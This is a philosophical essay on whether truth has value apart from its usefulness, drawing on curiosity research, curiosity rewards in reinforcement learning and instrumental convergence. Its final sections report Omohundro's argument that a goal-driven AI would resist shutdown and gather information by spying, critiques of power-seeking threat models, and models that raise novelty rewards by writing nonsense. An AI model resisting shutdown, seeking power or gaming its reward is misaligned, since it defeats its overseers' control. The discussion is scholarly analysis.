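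Treanor can answer that it isn't an intellectual preference either, because she is fond of Russell and an inquirer who cared only about truth would be indifferent between the envelopes. This is a good answer, but some of our preference for the stars may also come from the kind of creatures we are and what we happen to enjoy thinking about. If we set those influences aside and ask what such an inquirer would prefer, it is no longer obvious that we have firm judgments about the question, or that the firm judgment we started with was about it.

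So Treanor has shown that the usual argument for a second value is incomplete, but not that truth is the only value. Treanor also explicitly sets aside Grimm's doubt that a dust count has any value at all. The argument would still be useful to instrumentalists who say that everyone wants the truth. When critics object that nobody wants to count sand, these instrumentalists could reply that people want truth in larger amounts. But if the truth about Humphrey's siblings is a very small amount, the reader again has only a very small reason.

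### Caring about truth without caring about spoons

Pritchard (2024), in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, also denies that truth and significance are two separate goods. Pritchard holds that truth is valuable for its own sake, like friendship or beauty, and that this doesn't commit us to valuing every truth. Tigers are fierce even though some are tame, and truth could likewise be valuable even if some truths aren't.

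On this view, someone who would rather know a deep truth about the universe than the number of spoons in a kitchen cupboard shows a concern for truth. Pritchard again uses a map to explain what makes a truth deep. A rough map that gets the main contours of a region right is better than one that records a small corner of it in great detail. Significant truths help us understand how things fundamentally are. Pritchard distinguishes this from practical significance, which even a fact about spoons can have at a pub quiz.

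Kitcher would say that which map is better depends on who is using it. A hiker crossing the region needs the contours, while a plumber needs every pipe in one street. Pritchard can reply that understanding reality is a purpose of its own and that the rough map serves it best. This is a recognisable and admirable ambition, but it looks more like one thing a lover of truth might want than like what it is to care about truth.

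This account also leaves out that caring about truth seems to involve going by the evidence on whatever subject comes up, as well as seeking out the truths that matter. Suppose an astronomer with no interest in her cupboard opens it, sees six spoons, and concludes that there are nine. She can love truth without caring how many spoons there are, but concluding that there are nine is incompatible with loving truth. Pritchard explains why the reader in the waiting room needn't look Humphrey up, but Kelly asked why the reader should believe the profile. To answer that, an instrumentalist would need a goal that covers even subjects the reader doesn't care about.

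### Beliefs that are junk

All of these accounts concern which truths are good to have. Jane Friedman argued in 2018 for a stronger conclusion, that a person's interests help determine which beliefs they may form. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) sets out her argument and replies to it. A question is junk for someone if settling it would serve none of their interests. Friedman develops Harman's idea of avoiding clutter into the principle that a person must not believe an answer to a question that is junk for them. If so, she writes, "evidence alone doesn't demand belief", and it can't even permit belief on its own.

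Steglich-Petersen thought the profile permits the reader to believe that Humphrey was an only child, but Friedman's principle seems to forbid that belief.

One of Friedman's later examples makes the idea more attractive. Someone has to find out how many windows the Chrysler Building has, and stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count them. They could form well-supported beliefs about the people around them, but doing so would make them lose count, so Friedman thinks they ought not to form those beliefs.

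Balcerak Jackson and her co-authors answer with a case in which you have nothing to lose by forming a belief. You know that it will rain today, and that your neighbour always takes an umbrella to work when it does. The question whether the neighbour will take an umbrella today occurs to you. You don't care, but the answer is obvious, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with accepting it. Friedman's defenders could say that having the question in mind already gives you an interest in it. But then any question a person considers is exempt from the ban, so a person's interests do little to restrict what they may believe.

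Balcerak Jackson and colleagues propose that the norm applies to questions instead of beliefs, so we ought not to spend time asking junk questions. The person outside Grand Central goes wrong by starting to wonder about the crowd, before forming any belief about it. In another case, someone has to read a book of bird trivia closely because it contains hidden directions to a large sum of money. The reader will probably form some beliefs about birds that are useless to them, but does nothing wrong by forming them. They would be open to criticism only if they stopped to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

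This seems right, and it fits the magazine reader, who never asked about Humphrey either. Avoiding junk was meant to save effort, and keeping out a belief that forms by itself would take more effort than letting it in. Kelly can accept the revised norm in full, because it concerns what to think about, not what to conclude.

Friedman's principle wouldn't give instrumentalists what they need even if it were true. A belief is junk because of the question it answers, so if "Humphrey was an only child" is junk for the reader, "Humphrey was not an only child" is junk as well. The principle forbids both equally. Yet a reader who understood the profile and believed that Humphrey was not an only child would be making a mistake that a reader who believed he was would not.

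The value of truth has the same limitation. If it is worth knowing whether Humphrey was an only child, it is worth knowing whichever answer is correct, so this value doesn't favour either answer without evidence. As with the importance weights, changing the size of this value doesn't change which answer is best, so that depends only on the evidence.

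## Curiosity as a desire for truth

Curious people want answers whether or not they have any use for them. If everyone were curious about everything, believing the profile would serve a goal of the reader in the waiting room, and instrumentalists could appeal to the general desire for truth that their view now lacks. Foley appealed to curiosity when he argued that nearly everyone has the goal of believing truths. So did Goldman, who called curiosity "an interest in finding (and believing) truths" (quoted in Whitcomb 2010, *Curiosity was framed*). Curiosity helps instrumentalists only if curious people want the truth itself, not just the relief or good news that often comes with it, and are curious about subjects like Humphrey's siblings.

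### What satisfies a curious person

Whitcomb compares curiosity to hunger. A pill that made a starving person feel full would not satisfy their hunger, because hunger is a desire for food and the pill contains none. Similarly, Whitcomb thinks curiosity is a desire for knowledge, so merely becoming convinced of an answer doesn't satisfy it. Kvanvig had claimed that it does, since curiosity goes away once a person is convinced, whether or not they know the answer.

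In one of his arguments, Whitcomb imagines someone who holds one of ten million lottery tickets and wonders whether it will lose. Suppose it does. If a true and well-supported belief could satisfy curiosity, the ticket holder could satisfy theirs before the draw by concluding from the odds that the ticket will lose. That seems improper, and Whitcomb says this is because the odds don't give them knowledge. He also points out that it is odd to say, "I know that it's raining, but I'm curious: is it raining?"

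Small children and animals are curious too, though they probably have no concept of knowledge. Whitcomb answers that curiosity is directed at a question. A child can wonder what is in a box with some idea of boxes but none of knowing. Lockard objects to instrumentalism that children and animals can't want true beliefs. Whitcomb's view gives instrumentalists another reply, that children and animals can at least want answers.

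The psychologist George Loewenstein described curiosity as more like an itch. In *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), he proposed that people feel deprived when they notice a gap in what they know or understand. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it makes people act on impulse, and why the answer so often disappoints them. Golman and Loewenstein, in *The desire for knowledge and wisdom*, define an information gap as an uncertainty that a person is aware of, which we can represent as a question with several possible answers. Noordewier (2020) describes two motives in curiosity, a wish to stop not knowing and a wish to discover something new, and thinks how curiosity feels depends on which is stronger.

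Other theories of curiosity leave out questions. According to one, people are drawn to what is new. According to another, they are drawn to whatever they are getting better at predicting, an improvement researchers call learning progress.

Suppose someone watches a magic trick again and again. On Whitcomb's theory, she wants to know how the magician does it. On Loewenstein's, she wants to get rid of the nagging sense that she is missing something. If she were drawn only to novelty, she would lose interest after a few viewings, even if she hadn't worked out the trick. If she were drawn to learning progress, she would keep watching for as long as each viewing helped her predict the magician's next move. Of these four theories, only Whitcomb's makes curiosity straightforwardly a desire for something that requires truth, namely knowledge.

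### Paying for answers that change nothing

Anyone with a choice to make has reason to want useful information, so to study curiosity separately, researchers have to offer people or animals information they can't use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, did this with two macaque monkeys. On each trial, a monkey chose between two coloured targets by looking at one, and a few seconds later it received a big or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. But one colour brought up a shape that showed which drink was coming, while the other brought up a shape that gave no information about the drink. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other nearly always chose it.

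The monkeys might have used the warning to prepare for the drink, for example by tensing their cheeks to swish the water around, so the researchers ran a second version in which a meaningful shape always appeared before the water. The monkeys could choose only whether to see one immediately or after a delay, and they still preferred to find out immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices. The researchers also recorded from 47 cells in the midbrain that probably release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. Cells that responded to the prospect of more water tended to respond to the prospect of information too.

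Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, studied people. They gave 19 students 40 trivia questions and asked them to guess each answer, then to rate how curious they were about it and how confident they were in their guess. The students were generally most curious when they thought they had about an even chance of being right. The curve that best fitted their ratings was

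$$\text{curiosity} = -0.49 - 0.39P + 4.77P(1-P)$$

where *P* is the student's confidence, from 0 to 1, and curiosity is in standard deviations above or below that student's own average. At *P* = 0, curiosity is about half a standard deviation below average. It peaks at about half a standard deviation above average when *P* is 0.46, and falls to almost 0.9 below when the student is certain. This fits Loewenstein's theory, since people who know nothing about a subject may not notice a gap, and people who know the answer have already closed it.

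In another experiment, ten students had 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, so buying one answer meant doing without another. Twenty other students had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer, but could give up at any time and move on. In both groups, students were more likely to spend tokens or wait for an answer when they were more curious about it. Those in the second group waited an extra 3.7 seconds for each additional standard deviation of curiosity.

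Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, tested whether people would risk an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity or hunger. In their first experiment, 32 people watched videos of magic tricks and looked at pictures of food. After each one, a wheel showed their chance of winning a gamble, from 16.7 to 83.3 per cent. If they gambled and won, they might learn the secret of the trick or get the food at the end of the session. If they lost, they could expect a shock. They had already felt a sample shock, and they wore the electrodes throughout.

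People gambled less often when a shock was more likely, but at any given risk, they gambled more often when they were more curious about the trick. Each additional unit on the curiosity scale multiplied the odds of gambling by about 3.2. The participants had gone without food beforehand, and each additional unit of desire for the food multiplied the odds by about 3.1.

In a second experiment, Lau and his co-authors tested whether curiosity led people to gamble by making them think they were more likely to win. They asked 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding, and found no sign that more curious people were more optimistic. They then repeated the gamble with 61 people in a brain scanner, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. Curiosity again made people more willing to risk a shock, though this time it had less effect than hunger.

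### Good news and relief

People can want information without caring much about the truth. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) distinguish curiosity, which is wanting answers to questions that have caught one's attention, from two other motives. People also want information that will help them make decisions, and they want to enjoy good news and ignore bad news.

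The monkeys may have been after good news. Suppose that waiting for the water is worth 10 to a monkey that knows a big drink is coming, 2 to one that knows a small drink is coming, and 5 to one that doesn't know which to expect. The wait is then worth an average of 6 to a monkey that chooses the informative colour, and 5 to one that chooses the other. Even a monkey that cared nothing for knowledge would benefit from finding out, because the pleasure of looking forward to a big drink outweighs the disappointment of expecting a small one. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that their experiment doesn't rule this out. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* presents a model based on such anticipation that accounts for what monkeys did in a similar experiment.

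Trivia can bring good news too, because people like to hear that they guessed correctly. Kang and colleagues found that curiosity fell as their students approached certainty, but others have found that it rises with confidence. *Curiosity in younger and older adults* reports a strong link of this kind, and *The limits of curiosity?* describes two earlier studies with similar results and attributes them to a desire to confirm one's predictions. If that explanation is correct, some participants in trivia experiments may want to confirm their guesses more than they want to learn the answers.

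The desire for good news can't explain everything. People risked shocks to learn the secret of a magic trick, which is neither good news nor bad. According to *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, people also chose to look at pictures of death, violence and harm. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, discuss evidence that people have a strong urge to find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, even though the answer may make them regret their choice. They studied this urge in a final sample of 38 people, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been*, using a version of a game in which players pump up a balloon, earning more with each pump but losing their winnings if it bursts. A player who stops early and then asks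 how much further the balloon would have stretched has little to gain except the answer. The evidence from the pictures is weaker, because people may look at them for the thrill rather than to learn anything.

Relief is harder to rule out. Suppose the researchers had given a participant in the shock experiment a plausible but false explanation of the trick. She would have believed it, and the nagging feeling would have stopped. If she wanted only relief, she got what she wanted, but if Whitcomb is right, she only thinks she did, like the starving person who took the pill. Experiments in which people trust the answers they receive can't distinguish these possibilities, because people gain knowledge and relief at the same time.

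A better test would be to let people choose beforehand between the true explanation and a false one they would find just as convincing. Most would probably pick the true one and be annoyed to learn later that they had been given the false one. That would suggest that Whitcomb is right about what curious people want, even if Loewenstein is right about the feeling that drives them to look for it.

Instrumentalists need Whitcomb to be right, because if curiosity is only a desire for relief, a reader who wondered about Humphrey's siblings could satisfy it by becoming convinced that he had three sisters, whether or not that was true.

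### Rewarding a machine for its mistakes

Computer scientists have built versions of curiosity into machines. They have to specify exactly what to reward, which makes it easier to see how an attraction to surprise differs from an attraction to novelty or to learning progress.

Their starting point is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring more reward. If the only reward is at the exit of a large maze, the agent may wander for a very long time before it finds anything to learn from. So programmers add a second reward for exploring. In the simplest version, it works like this:

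1. A predictive model uses the agent's current observation and its chosen action to predict what it will observe next.
2. The agent takes the action, and the program compares the prediction with what happens.
3. The agent receives a reward equal to the size of the error.
4. The program trains the model on the new observation, so that it predicts better next time.

The agent therefore learns to go where the model predicts badly. As the model improves there, the reward shrinks, and the agent moves somewhere less familiar.

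*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach back at least as far as a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Deepak Pathak and colleagues developed a well-known version in 2017. Their method treats a large prediction error as a sign that the model hasn't yet captured how that part of the environment works (*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, 2026). Their model predicted only the features of a scene that helped identify what the agent had just done, so it could ignore things like leaves blowing in the wind.

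*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) groups this method with random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018. In random network distillation, a neural network with fixed, random settings turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network makes small errors on observations like those it has trained on and large errors on unfamiliar ones. The error therefore measures novelty, and the agent receives it as a reward.

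### The noisy television

Suppose a screen in the maze shows the result of a fair coin flip at every step, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Watching more flips cannot reduce this error, so an agent rewarded for its prediction errors will earn 0.25 from every flip forever.

In an ordinary room, by contrast, the error might be 1 on the first visit and halve with each visit after that. The agent's total reward from this room can be at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, however often it returns. The screen gives that much reward after eight flips and continues to give more. So the agent stops exploring and watches the screen, which researchers call the noisy-television problem.

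In another 1991 paper, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress instead, meaning the reduction in error. Suppose the model starts out 0.9 confident that each flip will be heads. As with credences about Humphrey, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$0.25 + (0.9 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41$$

Of the initial expected error of 0.41, 0.25 comes from the coin and 0.16 from the model's mistake about it. As the model learns that the coin is fair, the expected error falls to 0.25. The agent gets a total reward of 0.16 and then nothing more, so it has no reason to stay. The room gives a total reward of 1 as its error falls from 1 to 0, so it is now worth more than the screen.

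Elmoznino and colleagues state the problem as a theorem about surprise, which they measure by how improbable an observation was under the agent's model. Expected surprise is the sum of how much the agent can expect to learn about the fixed features of its environment and how much randomness would remain even if it knew them all. Suppose an agent has one coin that it knows is fair and another that it considers equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The first flip of either coin carries one bit of surprise. For the fair coin, that bit is all randomness, but for the other it is all information, because one flip shows which kind of coin it is. An agent rewarded for surprise would therefore get the same reward for flipping either coin, while an agent rewarded for learning would get a reward only for flipping the second.

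Rewarding learning progress takes a lot of computation, because the program normally has to retrain its model during exploration to find out how much each observation helped. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore tried using a model that can pick up patterns from a sequence of observations without retraining. Their program measures how much worse the model predicts later observations when one earlier observation is hidden. They proved that no reward based on finitely many of these predictions correctly measures what the agent learns in every environment. But in settings like a series of experiments, where each result depends on the agent's action and not its current situation, their reward gets closer to the correct value as the series gets longer.

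A reward for learning progress keeps the agent away from noise but not from trivia. A telephone directory looks as random as the coin flips, but its entries stay the same, so a model can learn each number and then predict it perfectly. An agent rewarded only for learning progress could spend a very long time reading the directory, because each new number is something to learn. Hardly anyone would want to do that, so human curiosity must be more selective than a desire to learn whatever there is to learn.

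### Surprise in the training of language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning by rewarding them for correct answers to mathematical problems. Models trained this way tend to settle too early on a few ways of solving problems. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for surprising answers, measured by how improbable an answer's words were, on average, according to the model that wrote it. With the bonus, a small model's average score on four sets of mathematical problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent.

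Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, because a model can easily produce improbable text by writing nonsense. They also had to phase it out, because when they kept it at full strength throughout training, the average score was 48.2 per cent, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus high at first and then cut it sharply.

Others have run into the same difficulty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a penalty to keep a few extremely improbable words from dominating the curiosity reward. For a language model, nonsense is much like the noisy television, because it is always surprising but there is nothing to learn from it.

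Dai and colleagues also trained several estimators to predict how well an answer in progress would turn out, and gave the model a bonus for writing answers on which their predictions differed. With four estimators, the average score was 48.5 per cent, compared with 46.5 per cent for the standard version of that training method. The predictions differed less as training went on, so the bonus shrank by itself.

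In all of these systems, a separate reward or check has to favour correct answers, because a reward for surprise doesn't. The mobile agents in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* behave more like a person with a question. When an agent is uncertain how to use an unfamiliar app, it looks up information about the app and stores it on a card for later. But it does this to complete its tasks, so it isn't an example of wanting truth for its own sake.

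### Why indifference remains

The experiments with people do support part of what Foley said. Someone who risks a shock to find out how a trick works plainly wants the answer, although it won't help her do anything. In decision theory, information that can't affect a choice has no value unless the person wants the information itself, and curiosity can make her want it. If Whitcomb is right that only knowledge satisfies curiosity, a curious person has a goal that guessing and wishful thinking won't serve.

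But people are curious about some questions and not others. In an experiment reported in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, participants could do a task to get the answer to a question. They did so on 83 per cent of the trials where they gave their curiosity the highest rating, but on only 5 per cent where they gave it the lowest. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo also note that people aren't always curious about what they don't know, and try to work out what makes them curious when they are.

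Foley's defenders could say that the participants wanted all the answers at least a little, but that some weren't worth the effort. The experiment can't rule this out. But such a weak desire would give only a weak reason for belief, as with the unicycles in Mexico City.

Curiosity also begins with a question. Schmitt and Lahroodi think that it arises when something draws a person's attention, and that it is largely independent of the person's earlier interests. So a reader with no interest in politicians could become curious about Humphrey's family if something made them wonder about it. In the waiting room, though, the reader learns whether Humphrey had siblings before anything makes them wonder.

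Even when people are curious, what they have reason to believe can differ from what would satisfy their curiosity. The ticket holder in Whitcomb's example has excellent evidence that the ticket will lose, and so a strong epistemic reason to believe it. But believing it before the draw won't satisfy their curiosity, because they still won't know whether it will lose. An instrumentalist who appeals to curiosity therefore has to find another goal to explain the ticket holder's reason.

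Curiosity is also short-lived, as Loewenstein noticed, but reasons for belief are not. Suppose a participant risks a shock, wins, and learns that the magician used a hidden thread. Disappointed, she stops caring how the trick works. If her reason to believe in the thread came from her curiosity, she would have lost that reason too. But if she then concluded that the magician had used magnets, while remembering that she had seen the thread, she would be making the same mistake as the reader who decides that Humphrey had three sisters.

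## The parallel claim that AI systems will seek accurate beliefs

An artificial agent may look for information even if it isn't curious, because the information may help it achieve its goal. Some writers on AI argue that information can help with almost any goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for this in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. For example, a robot built only to win chess games would win more with better algorithms and could not win if it were switched off, so he expects it to improve itself and resist being switched off. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that such systems will be motivated to acquire information, whether through trade, spying or better sensors.

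The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. It also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, so many kinds of agent will want to reason better, and for similar reasons they "will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". Bostrom repeated the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

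One of Bostrom's imaginary agents wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Sosa saw no value in knowing such a number, but to find it, this agent would also need to know about tides, digging equipment and electricity.

### Comparison with Kornblith

The argument closely resembles Kornblith's:

| | Kornblith | The claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Everyone has desires. | A capable agent has some final goal, which could be almost anything. |
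| Choice | To satisfy them, people compare the costs and benefits of what they could do. | The agent takes the actions it expects to serve its goal best. |
| Accuracy | The comparison goes wrong if their beliefs are false. | The agent's plans go wrong if its beliefs are false. |
| Conclusion | Everyone has a reason to favour a truth-producing cognitive system. | Capable agents will tend to seek accurate beliefs. |

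The two arguments have matching premises, but Kornblith's conclusion is about what people have reason to do, while Bostrom's is about what agents will do. To get from the first to the second, we have to assume that the agent will notice what serves its goal and act on it. People often don't; for example, someone who wants to live to ninety may still smoke. Bostrom therefore concentrates on very intelligent agents, which are more likely to recognise what would help them.

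Bostrom claims only that agents tend to acquire information that serves their goals, and Kelly's objection doesn't refute that prediction. Suppose the sand-counting agent scans the magazine profile of Humphrey and forms no belief about his siblings. Kelly would say the agent had a reason to form one. Bostrom could agree or disagree without changing his prediction.

But one of Kelly's premises, that many truths serve none of a person's goals, limits the prediction. Bostrom accepts this limit and sees no general reason to expect agents to seek knowledge that will never affect their decisions. An agent may also do without knowledge that is too hard to acquire, or rely on an expert. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

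Omohundro also uses a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility by some set of probabilities. They could, for instance, offer it a series of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose money on overall. The theorem doesn't show that the agent's beliefs will be accurate, because its probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be badly wrong. Bostrom adds that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker has little reason to remove every inconsistency.

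### What a versatile agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about accuracy itself. The agent's environment has a finite number of states. A state might consist of the positions of a robot and of the doors in a building. The agent always sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities.

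Each goal the agent receives is either a series of sub-goals to achieve in order or a choice between several such series. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.72.

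Richens and colleagues show how to work out a world model just from the actions the agent chooses when given different goals. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

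| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have accurate information about its environment if its goals are long enough.

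In the proof, the agent makes choices that amount to bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7. The robot can meet its goal either by opening the door more than *r* times in 10 pushes or by opening it at most *r* times, and its actions show which one it is pursuing. The best choice is "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less, and "at most *r*" when *r* is 7 or more. If the robot switches at 7, the probability that a push opens the door must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70, which narrows the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704. A robot that sometimes chooses badly may switch at the wrong point, so a higher failure rate allows a larger error in the estimated probability.

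Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents all failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models that Richens and colleagues recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result is different for agents that look only one step ahead. If a robot's goal is to get through either of two doors with its next action, it needs to know only which door is more likely to open. It will make the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals put no limits on any single probability, so such an agent doesn't need a world model.

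### Why the theorem leaves out Humphrey

Even agents with long goals can be ignorant of rare events. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of some outcome. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 501, the formula allows an error of about 0.002, twice the outcome's probability, so the agent could act as if the outcome never happened.

A more important limit is that the theorem covers a whole environment only because it assumes that the agent is good at goals involving every part of it. The proof finds the probability that the door will open by giving the robot goals about opening that door. If the robot is good only at goals unrelated to the lift, the theorem doesn't imply that it knows anything about the lift.

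Bostrom's sand-counter has a single final goal, which is to count sand. This involves many smaller tasks, so the agent may need to be quite versatile, but only in matters that affect the counting. Humphrey's siblings don't affect how any of the agent's actions turn out, so it could do its job as well as possible without any information about them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a model need only capture properties relevant to its purpose.

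The theorem is also not directly about belief. Richens and colleagues say it shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan or knows what it contains. Unlike the reader of the profile, an agent that sees the whole state never has to infer a hidden fact from evidence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

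### Objections to instrumental convergence

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* lists epistemic instrumentalism and Bostrom's thesis as two uses of the same idea, that some things promote almost any goal. Sharadin defends instrumentalism about belief but argues that Bostrom's use of the idea fails.

The argument is about what it means to promote a goal. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this doesn't specify what the action is being compared with. The comparison can't always be with doing nothing, because that is sometimes the best way to succeed, as when a job applicant would annoy the employer by getting in touch. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but not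 compared with acquiring moderate ones, since someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

Sharadin's argument is about resources, but we can apply the same reasoning to knowledge. The person who wants gum is more likely to get it if they have true beliefs about where the shop is rather than false ones. Knowing everything, rather than just where the shop is and what gum costs, doesn't make them any more likely to get it. So the argument counts against the idea that agents will want unlimited knowledge, but not against the more modest claim that they will want accurate beliefs about what affects their goals.

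Bostrom's partial reply is that an agent with a small goal might never be sure it had achieved that goal. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could count them repeatedly. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 100 and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance, the first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. An agent with no other use for its time would keep checking. But this doesn't show that every subject would matter to the agent, because all its checking would be about whether it had 32 paperclips.

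Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. To find out what agents would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. The value Sia gives to each way the world could go is independent of the value it gives to the others, so in any single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

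Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. None of these is a bias towards cognitive enhancement. The first may even count against it, because Sia can't predict what she would choose once she became more intelligent.

But the bias towards having more choices seems to favour free information. The walker deciding whether to take an umbrella had two plans without a forecast and four with one. Suppose Sia faces that decision with a perfect forecast and a 0.4 chance of rain. There are eight outcomes, depending on whether she looks at the forecast, whether it rains and whether she takes the umbrella. If their values are independent draws from the same normal distribution, she will prefer to look about 57 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, her random desires favour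 outcomes in which she doesn't look.

That is only a slight bias. Oddly, the figure would still be 57 per cent if the question were whether Humphrey was an only child, also with a probability of 0.4. Random desires give every outcome a different value, so Sia would want to know about Humphrey before deciding whether to take an umbrella. The model leaves out the indifference that Kelly's cases depend on. Real AI systems probably won't have random desires like these, and Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it.

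Gallow also describes a case in which Sia would give up something she wants to avoid information. She wants only paperclips, and a perfect predictor has given her 100 if he expected her to hand one back later, and none if he didn't. She can give up 90 to avoid finding out which he did. If she finds out, she will have no reason to hand one back, so the predictor will have given her none. If she doesn't, then on one theory of rational choice she will hand one back, because doing so is a sign that she received the 100, and she will end up with 9. An agent that could commit itself in advance to handing one back would keep 99 and wouldn't need to avoid the information. Bostrom allows for such cases, noting that the usual proof that information never has negative value assumes that other agents can't see inside the agent making the decision.

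Many critics of instrumental convergence are disputing a stronger conclusion than the claim that AI systems will seek accurate beliefs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither informal arguments nor theorems establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a serious threat to humanity's survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity for it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues that the philosophical criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what evidence is needed. The claim about accurate beliefs needs less support than the stronger conclusion because it leaves open how far an agent would go to get them.

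### Which replies to Kelly carry over

Some instrumentalist replies to Kelly work better as predictions than as accounts of reasons. One was that any truth might turn out to be useful. That remote possibility couldn't explain why the reader's reason seems strong, but a prediction doesn't have to. If the profile is worth 0.00001 to an agent, and the resources needed to store it are worth less than that in any other use, the agent should store it. According to Omohundro, an efficient system would divide its storage among its memories so that a little extra space would be worth the same for each of them. An agent with plenty of storage might therefore keep a fact about Humphrey that an agent short of storage would delete.

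The reply that errors spread also applies to AI systems. Some errors are harmless, like the one about rain in Paris, but an agent that can't tell in advance which ones are may do best to avoid them all. A single method of learning from evidence may also be more efficient than one that makes exceptions. The agent could then end up with accurate beliefs about Humphrey as a by-product. This is less likely for an agent that can redesign itself, as Omohundro expects advanced systems to do, because it might find an efficient way to ignore whole subjects.

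Appeals to a group's aims are harder to extend to AI systems. Even if a group's aims give all its members reasons, as Dyke thinks, a member who doesn't share those aims may ignore the reasons. If other agents reward accuracy and punish carelessness, an artificial agent may well take more care, but only because carelessness would then interfere with its own goals.

Steglich-Petersen's appeal to the goals people ought to have is even less useful for prediction. If his gardener were an artificial agent whose only goal was a green lawn, and nobody would stop it from using the chemical, Bostrom's thesis would give no reason to expect the agent to find out whether the chemical harms the environment.
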